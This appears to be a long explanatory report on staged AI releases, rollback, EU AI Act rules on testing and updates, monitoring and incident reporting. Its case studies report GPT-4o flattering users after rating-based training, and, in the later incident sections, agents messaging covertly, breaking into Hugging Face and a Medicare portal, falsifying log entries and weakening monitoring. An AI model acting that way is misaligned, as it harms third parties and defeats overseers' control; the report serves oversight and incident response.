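All these calculations assume that the firm measures the harm. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

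OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests before the release generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

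OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests used the same kind of ratings among their measures, so a bigger test would probably not have helped. A model that has learned to please people in the moment will do well on such a measure however many people take part. Operators should therefore include at least one measure that was not used in training, such as a specialist's review of a random sample of conversations.

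By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Releasing the update to 5% of users for the first week would have exposed far fewer people, but OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem because fewer users would have complained.

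OpenAI then announced several changes:

- problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good;
- the tests before release include sycophancy;
- some updates go first to users who volunteer to try them and give feedback;
- hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the decision;
- OpenAI announces small updates too, with their known limitations.

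The first change is probably the most important because it means a release can be stopped because a tester is uneasy about it. Previously, testers could raise concerns, but OpenAI did not have to act on them.

### Rare users, slow harms and drift

Some faults affect only people who use a system in an unusual way. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its programming agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the agent kept clearing its reasoning on every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug got past code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

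Two other changes that spring made the diagnosis harder. Anthropic had lowered the agent's default reasoning effort and later told it to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The instruction to write less had shown no problem in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's system prompt. It also plans gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might make the agent less capable. During a soak period, a version stays at one stage for a while before moving to the next.

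An operator can look for such faults by comparing the versions separately for long sessions, less common languages or particular customers. But each group has fewer requests than the whole, and 20 separate comparisons produce more false alarms than one.

A fault can also grow after the canary has ended. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine and unrelated change to traffic distribution raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour two days later. Anthropic normally deploys to small canary groups first, but its evaluations didn't detect the problem, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Monitoring has to continue after full release because the system around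 a model can change after the canary test.

Some harms develop too slowly for an ordinary canary release to detect. For example, a user may come to depend on a chatbot over several months. The operator can keep a small random group of users on the old version after the release and later compare them with users of the new one. This works only while the old version remains safe to use and the model's supplier still offers it.

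Conditions may also change during the comparison. If the firm compares 2.5 in December with 2.4 in November, the holidays may explain the difference. Running both versions over the same days, on randomly chosen conversations, largely solves this problem, but the December result may still not hold in January. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, points out that a system can stop meeting its requirements without a change to any part of it, because the world it deals with has changed.

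Such drift can make a canary counterproductive. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic retraining of prediction models on 13 streams of changing data. When retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. While a canary is running, the outdated model keeps making mistakes, and the correct answers needed to judge its replacement may arrive late. But the test counted every error equally, which makes it a poor model of an office agent, since leaking one customer record can matter more than sending a thousand clumsy emails.

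### Giving a system to vetted partners first

An operator can release a system to a random share of traffic to measure faults, or to a chosen group of users to limit who could misuse it.

In 2026, Anthropic gave chosen groups access to Claude Mythos, a line of models unusually good at finding security flaws in software. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in early April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more on 2 June, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that a week later Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to everyone, but gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who already had the preview.

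By late November, the two lines differed mainly in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cyberattacks. By default, customers of the Mythos models must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

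A 1% canary would not have served this purpose. If the operator assigns accounts at random, an attacker who opens 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the canary. Vetted partners, however, are a poor sample of the public. Security teams that scan their own code will reveal little about how a model responds to a lonely teenager. An operator worried about both misuse and ordinary faults can release to one group at a time, starting with a random share of each.

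Trusted users can also test a system's safeguards. In June 2026, OpenAI gave a few partners early access to its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to find out whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work.

The US government had asked OpenAI to restrict its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of partners at about 20. Anthropic faced a directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it took both models offline days after their launch to comply, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

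Operators of powerful models need to be able to switch off one group's access without affecting the others, and to keep a record of who had access to which version and when. Even a release to a few partners may legally count as a release.

### What to roll back together

Alenezi defines a version as the code, data, rules for preparing the data, model, prompts and the environment they run in. If the firm restores only some of these, it gets a mixture that nobody has tested.

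| Part | What may go wrong if it stays at the new version |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The old instructions may not suit it, and the original fault may remain |
| Prompts | Instructions written for the new model may make the old one worse |
| Tools and their descriptions | The old agent may send arguments that a tool no longer accepts |
| Search indexes | The old agent may find the wrong documents |
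| Memory | The old agent may misread notes saved in a new format |
| Filters and permissions | The old agent may keep access that only the new one needed |
| Routing settings | Some requests may still go to the new version |

The search index is easy to forget when planning a return to an earlier version. Many agents search documents by using a separate model to convert each one into a list of numbers, then looking for lists similar to the question's. If version 2.5 came with a new conversion model, the old agent's numbers no longer match the index, and its searches may return irrelevant documents without any error message. The firm should keep the old index until it is sure it won't need to go back.

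Lonkar recommends preparing and testing a rollback procedure that includes the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and outside services, and any steps needed to convert stored data back. Testing matters because rollbacks often fail. In robot simulations by Qin and colleagues, they succeeded in 79.8% of cases where an active version had begun to behave worse. The operator should also find out how long its supplier will keep offering the old model, because it can't roll back to one that has been withdrawn.

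The firm doesn't always have to return to the old version everywhere. Qin and colleagues also describe demoting a version to shadow deployment or restricting it to less risky settings. If 2.5 makes mistakes only with outside recipients, the firm could keep using it for internal email. If corrupted input data caused the problem, changing the version may not help. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore classify rollbacks by cause, and after one caused by corrupted data, they don't normally allow retraining until the data have recovered.

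Some data must not be rolled back. If the firm restores yesterday's copy of a database that also contains the log, it deletes the record of the failed release. The firm should therefore store the log separately and record the rollback as a new entry in it. The restored copy may also contain personal data that the firm has since erased at someone's request, in which case the firm has to erase it again.

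### What rollback can't undo

Rolling back a system restores an earlier configuration but doesn't undo what the newer version has already done. Suppose version 2.5 emails confidential summaries to 40 outsiders before an engineer rolls the system back to version 2.4. The rollback stops further emails, but the 40 already sent stay in their recipients' inboxes. The firm has to find those emails in the log by version number, ask the recipients to delete them, and tell the customers whose information they contained.

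Lonkar calls such repairs compensating actions, and they work better for some actions than for others. A refund largely makes up for a mistaken charge, but a second email cannot make Lee forget what was in the first. Lonkar therefore wants operators to identify irreversible actions before they enable a new version, and to apply stricter controls to those actions. For email, the firm could require approval for each message during the canary, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the engineer on duty can still cancel them. Ten minutes is enough to catch a fault that sets off an alarm at once, but not one discovered when a recipient complains the next day.

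If version 2.5 has sent an email but not yet recorded the task as complete, version 2.4 may take over the task and send the email again. The harness should therefore check the mail gateway's record of sent messages before it resumes any task.

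## Fitting a staged release to the legal rules on testing and changes

The AI Act has no category for a shadow deployment or a canary release. It distinguishes between developing a system, testing it in real-world conditions and supplying it for use. Suppose the software firm releases its hiring agent in stages after 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties for such systems begin. The stages would probably count as follows:

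| Stage | Probable legal category | What the firm needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on invented or past applications | Development, which the Act exempts | Nothing under the Act, though data protection law applies |
| Shadow deployment on live applications | Unclear, possibly testing in real-world conditions | Legal advice, or the approval that Article 60 requires |
| Trial of the first version with one employer | Placing on the market, unless it qualifies as real-world testing | A finished conformity assessment, or an approved test plan |
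| Canary of an update to an assessed version | Supply of the same system, unless the update is a substantial modification | A recorded reason why it isn't one, or a new conformity assessment |
| Widening the share | No new category | Nothing more, if the version hasn't changed |

No provision of the Act makes a staged release proof of compliance. A firm that releases an unassessed hiring agent to 1% of its customers breaks the same rule as a firm that releases it to all of them.

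### When a trial counts as a release

Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. The July 2026 amendment left these definitions unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. They contain no minimum number of users and no exception for pilots, so a free four-week trial with one employer counts if the agent scores real applicants. An employer that builds its own agent puts it into service as soon as one department uses it to fill a real vacancy.

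According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the exemption for older systems also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design remains unchanged.

After the deadline, the firm must finish the conformity assessment before the first trial. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring systems carry out this assessment themselves, so the firm won't have to wait for an independent body. But its tests, risk management and technical documentation must be complete before a canary starts. Results from an ordinary canary therefore come too late for the first assessment.

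### What the testing exemption covers

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system is placed on the market or put into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. (A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems that exist solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't help a firm that sells hiring software.)

Offline tests clearly fall within the exemption, but shadow deployments are harder to classify. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and assess conformity. A shadow version that reads live applications might meet this definition even though its scores have no effect. Running it on copies of last month's applications in the firm's test environment would provide much the same information and fit the exemption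 better.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, discusses A/B tests of updates to a service already on sale. Such a test could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. A broad research exemption would let firms escape the Act by calling every release a test, while a narrow one could make routine product testing expensive. (The paper's series received support or input from companies with an interest in the answer, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but they are not responsible for its content.) For a hiring agent, the narrow reading seems safer, because the test affects which real applicants get rejected.

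The Commission has promised to prioritize guidance on the research exemptions, according to a Commission document on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments. The guidance will matter especially for general-purpose models, because developers often put these models on public comparison sites before release, and CERRE finds no equivalent of Article 60 for them.

### Testing on real applicants under Article 60

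Article 60 lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before the system is on the market. The conditions include:

- the provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority, which approves it or doesn't reply within 30 days (where national law doesn't accept silence as approval, the provider must wait for an answer);
- the provider registers the test in an EU database;
- the test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more if the provider explains the need to the authority beforehand;
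- the people taking part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason;
- the provider and any deployer agree on their roles, and qualified people at both oversee the test;
- it is possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions effectively.

Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a real-world test counts as a release unless it meets all the conditions. If the firm forgets to collect consent, the trial may therefore count as the release of an unassessed system. Some police tests are exempt from the consent rule.

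Consent also affects how the firm designs the trial. The employer has to ask applicants before the agent scores them, and anyone who refuses needs an equally good alternative, such as review by a recruiter. Applicants may still fear that refusing will count against them, so an authority could doubt that they consented freely. If 600 of 1,000 applicants agree, the firm can randomly assign 300 of them to the agent and 300 to a recruiter. This comparison is fair, but the result may not hold for applicants who refuse.

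An agent's rejections of job applicants are difficult to reverse. A recruiter can withdraw a rejection while the job is open, but withdrawing it is little use after someone else has signed the contract. The firm should therefore hold back the agent's rejections until a recruiter has confirmed them.

The time limit restricts how much an employer can learn from a trial. An employer with 100 consenting applicants a month would test the system on 600 people in six months. If a certain harm affects none of them, the employer can be 95% confident only that the harm's true rate is below about one in 200.

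The provider must date and document each consent and give the applicant a copy. It must also tell the authority if it suspends the test or ends it early, and report the final outcome. The audit trail should therefore contain the plan, its submission date, the authority's reply, every consent and withdrawal, and every decision that someone reversed. Applicants who withdraw can ask for the immediate deletion of their personal data, so the firm needs to be able to erase one person's data while keeping the rest of the log intact.

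Article 60, on real-world testing, previously covered only Annex III systems. The 2026 amendment extended it to products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for cars, aircraft and machinery. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, three new provisions on testing and sandboxes began to apply on 2 August 2026.

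### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Every member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other member states. A sandbox can include tests on real people, and since the amendment the plan for those tests has been part of the sandbox plan.

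The authority advises the provider on how to comply. If the provider keeps to the plan and follows the advice in good faith, the authority does not fine it for breaches of the Act, but the provider remains liable for any damage to others. The authority can stop the tests if they reveal a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

Afterwards, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. The provider may use the report to demonstrate compliance, and market surveillance authorities and assessment bodies must take it "positively into account". For a small firm with an unusual system, this may be a good reason to apply. But the report is meant to speed up the conformity assessment and does not replace it.

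### When an update needs a new assessment

Once the hiring agent is on the market, the firm has to decide whether each update is a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. CERRE notes that under the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

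The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded more strictly. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance and lists a new operating system as an example. Read literally, it could require a new assessment for a routine server upgrade, although recitals explain a law and don't override its articles. The Blue Guide more sensibly lets software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

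The Act doesn't specify how large an effect must be. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), but CERRE reported in June 2026 that these were still in preparation.

A provider can avoid some new assessments by planning changes in advance. Article 43(4), which the 2026 amendment did not change, contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Under this exception, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The exception is mainly for systems that adapt automatically, whereas the firm's engineers update the hiring agent by hand. But the firm can instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes foreseen or planned changes for every kind of system.

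The firm should declare the range of each planned change, the tests it will run and the results that would stop the release. A sentence such as "we may improve the model from time to time" covers almost any change and would probably not convince any authority. CERRE argues that the changes a learning system makes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and the same limits make sense for manual updates.

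The firm has to classify an update before the canary starts, so it needs offline tests that can show whether the update affects compliance. If the canary shows that the new version passes far fewer women, the classification may have been wrong, and the firm may have supplied an unassessed system for several days. It should roll back the update, keep the original classification on file unchanged, and record the mistake.

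Small updates can also add up. Suppose the firm treats an update as harmless if it widens the gap between men's and women's pass rates by less than half a percentage point. Ten updates that each add 0.4 points would widen the gap by 4 points, yet each would count as harmless. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodic reassessments to catch this, while acknowledging the extra burden. A simpler precaution is to compare every new version with the version the firm originally assessed, as well as with its predecessor.

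### Three updates to the hiring agent

Suppose the firm's conformity assessment covers an agent that gives external applicants for warehouse jobs a score from 0 to 100. The documentation allows cut-off scores from 35 to 50 and includes tests of pass rates by sex and age across that range.

| Update | Likely classification | Evidence to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raising the cut-off from 40 to 45 | Not a substantial modification | The declared range, the test results at 45, both values, and who approved the change and when |
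| Replacing the base model | Probably a substantial modification, unless the assessment planned for it in detail | Both model versions, test results for each group, the reasons for the classification and any new assessment |
| Scoring current employees for promotion | Almost certainly a substantial modification | The new intended purpose, a new risk assessment, tests on promotion cases, the new conformity assessment and the date the new use began |

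An entry for the first update might look like this (the values are invented):

```
type=ChangeClassification   2028-05-03T10:20:00Z   decided_by=s.brandt
change       cut-off 40 -> 45
baseline     hiring-agent 3.1, conformity assessment CA-3
covered by   CA-3, planned changes: cut-off 35 to 50
tests        T-118, pass rates by sex and age at 45, within limits
decision     not a substantial modification
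next step    canary on 5% of new vacancies from 2028-05-05
```

The canary release covers a share of vacancies rather than a share of applicants, so everyone who applies for the same job faces the same cut-off. CERRE treats a change of cut-off as a borderline case because it can alter the system's risks even if the code and training data stay the same. The tests at a cut-off of 45 are therefore at least as important as the declared range.

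The firm will find it difficult to plan for a base model that doesn't exist yet. It could commit in advance to a full set of tests and limits, but a new model may fail in ways the tests don't cover. Because the firm carries out the assessment itself, repeating it will usually be better than defending a doubtful exception later.

The new use closely resembles an example in the CERRE paper, in which a retailer's personnel department reconfigures a recruitment system to evaluate staff for promotion. If the employer makes such a change itself, it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to do the new assessment. Extending the agent from warehouse jobs to all jobs is harder to classify, because the purpose is still recruitment. The firm could reduce the doubt by including those jobs in its original assessment, but it would then have to test the agent on them too.

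### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application. Congress wrote this procedure into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The guidance divides a plan into:

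- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test them;
- a protocol that covers the data, retraining, tests and acceptance criteria, and how the manufacturer will introduce the update and inform users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist ultrasound training take usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

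With an authorised plan, the manufacturer knows that the regulator has accepted both the range of changes and the tests. The firm behind the hiring agent has no such assurance, because nobody outside the firm has to approve its planned changes. A market surveillance authority may later decide that the documentation didn't foresee one of them. But the FDA expects modifications to stay within the device's intended use, so a similar plan for the hiring agent could cover the new cut-off, and perhaps a well-specified change of model, but not its use for promotions.

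An EU provider could use the same three parts in its technical documentation. They would have no special legal status under the AI Act, but they would give an authority a clear account of what the provider had foreseen and how it planned to test each change.

### Monitoring after the release

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies. This post-market monitoring must follow a plan in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems begin. The amending regulation makes the template voluntary.

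The firm can reuse much of its canary for this purpose:

| Canary measure | Question for post-market monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| Pass rates by sex and age | Does the agent still treat groups within the assessed limits? |
| Share of scores that recruiters overrule | Is the agent still accurate, and do people still oversee it? |
| Actions missing from the log | Does the logging still work? |
| Hidden instructions that got past the filters | Is the agent still secure? |

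Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether a system complies with the Act's requirements, which a canary release can't show just by comparing two versions. Suppose the conformity assessment sets a limit of 3 percentage points on the gap between men's and women's pass rates. If the gap has drifted to 4 points in the old version and is 3.8 in the new one, the new version is better but still over the limit. The monitoring plan should therefore include fixed limits from the conformity assessment as well as comparisons with the previous version.

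The deployer will hold some of the necessary data. The firm may know whom the agent rejected but not whether the people the employer hired did the job well. Its contract with the employer should specify which results the employer will share, how often and in what form.

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update could improve the risk scores for elderly patients, stay within its declared plan and still make the alarms less reliable. A canary release judged only on the accuracy of the scores would look like a success. To notice the problem, the scoring vendor would also need data on missed and false alarms from the ward.

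## Reconstructing and reporting an incident

Suppose the change of cut-off in the hiring agent goes wrong. Since 5 May 2028 the software firm has used a cut-off of 45 instead of 40 on 5% of new vacancies. On Monday 22 May an employer complains that few women reached its shortlist for a warehouse job. The firm has to find out what happened, stop it and decide whom to tell. It has to act quickly because its software deletes the model's written reasoning after 30 days, and the first deletions are due on 7 June.

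### From a complaint to a timeline

A workable order is:

1. Suspend the deletion of every record that may matter, including encryption keys, and copy the records to storage that neither the agent nor the team under investigation can change.
2. Save the exact version and settings, then stop the system or roll it back. If people are still being harmed, stop it first.
3. Put all events on one timeline, in one time zone, with the source of each time.
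4. Look up the versions, instructions and approvals that applied at the time, not the current ones.
5. Mark each finding as established, inferred or unknown.
6. Notify whoever needs to know, and record who received which notice and when.

Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring they were under, which is a good reason to keep records outside their reach before anything goes wrong.

The firm's timeline might look like this (the values are invented, and all times are UTC):

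```
05-03 10:20  s.brandt classifies cut-off 40 -> 45 as planned   change record
05-05 08:00  canary starts on 5% of new vacancies              release record
05-08 09:14  agent scores first application for job W-88       agent's log
05-15 07:00  alert: pass-rate gap above limit, job W-88        monitoring
05-19 18:00  job W-88 closes with 400 applications             employer's system
05-22 11:05  employer's complaint arrives                      support inbox
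05-22 14:30  an engineer opens the alert of 15 May             monitoring
05-22 15:10  cut-off returns to 40                             release record
```

The timeline needs to include both when software raised each alert and when a person first read it. Here the two times are a week apart, and the agent kept rejecting applicants during that week.

The firm can then sort its findings:

| Finding | Status | Basis |
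| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 200 women and 70 of 200 men passed | Established, if the employer's data on sex are right | The agent's log and the employer's records |
| With a cut-off of 40, 80 women and 84 men would have passed | Established | Recalculation from the logged scores |
| Many women scored 40 to 44 because the agent marks down part-time work | Inferred | The reasoning mentions part-time work for 23 of the 40 women in that range |
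| The agent treated women the same way in other vacancies | Unknown | Nobody has checked yet |

Simple arithmetic shows that the new cut-off widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 15. The explanation about part-time work is much less certain, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its score. The firm could test it by rescoring the same applications with the part-time work described as full-time. Even if the explanation is correct, the firm wouldn't know whether it had broken discrimination law, or whether the person who approved the change should have foreseen the result.

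### Three legal clocks

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one where the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination in hiring would count as a fundamental rights breach.

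Article 55 imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Latest time | Counted from |
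| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 73 | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | When the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident |
| Article 55 and the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 15 days, or 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach and 2 for critical infrastructure | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
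| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | When the developer discovers the risk |

The Article 73 periods are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The firm's limit is 6 June if it became aware on 22 May, but 30 May if the unread alert of 15 May counts as awareness. The Act doesn't settle whether it does, so a cautious firm would use the earlier date. The firm can send an incomplete first report and add to it later. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A saved copy of the version lets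 the firm experiment without altering the original.

Article 73 doesn't list what a report must contain, but under the code of practice, a report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and a root cause analysis. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A report under SB 53 can be much shorter. It has to give the date, a plain description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

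SB 53's reporting deadlines apply to only four categories of incident. Three require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of these rules requires a company to tell the people or organisations it harmed, but other law may. If the office agent emails a customer's details to a stranger, the GDPR normally requires the company to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The company must also tell the customer without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

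### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission |
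| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal server. They take it offline and preserve its storage |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
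| 19 July | Another alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders start stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had alerts two weeks before the break-in, and people read them. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, so nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood the full situation. Hugging Face found the intrusion first. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI.

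OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who decides whether to pause a system, notify others and restore service. Any operator could write such rules before its first incident. A decision not to stop, like the one on 27 June, should also have its own entry in the audit trail.

The two companies needed each other's records to make the connection. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files it had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

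### What outside investigators could establish

Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI chose which period they would investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also admits that some drafting decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, except where the report notes it.

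The researchers could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the message board. These transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board were a far better basis for the investigation.

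Even these records had several weaknesses:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones.
- Some activity was missing. The researchers took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one, much like a reconciliation with a second writer. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
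- About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Those the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit it. METR considers significant changes unlikely but possible.

No team could have read all this in six days, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. It wrote over a thousand pages and made errors that took some time to find. In one case it did not say explicitly that an agent had acted deceptively. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. An investigator in this position should at least read the most important passages in the original and have a model from another developer repeat part of the work.

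Better records also changed the account of the agents' motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scoring worked. METR's account is better supported, but it remains an inference because it relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

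METR did not try to decide who was at fault, and it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to include an analysis of root causes, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The test also contained tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and on-call staff let it continue. The records can establish each of these facts, but not how much blame to assign to each.

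### Finding incidents in old transcripts

A company may hold a complete record of an incident for months without knowing that it happened. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. The team found it during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

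Such a search can miss incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting material requested by METR, an outside organisation.

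Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring but only a weak test of the method, because a search with an 80% chance of finding each such incident would still have a 41% chance of finding all four. An operator could test its search better by planting a few dozen invented incidents in copies of old transcripts.

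A company should state which records it searched, how it searched them and how many of the already known incidents the search found. Without these details, a statement that it found no evidence of other incidents is only weak evidence that there were none.

### Telling those affected

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that receives tips from the public about a "security vulnerability". The agency's security staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay.

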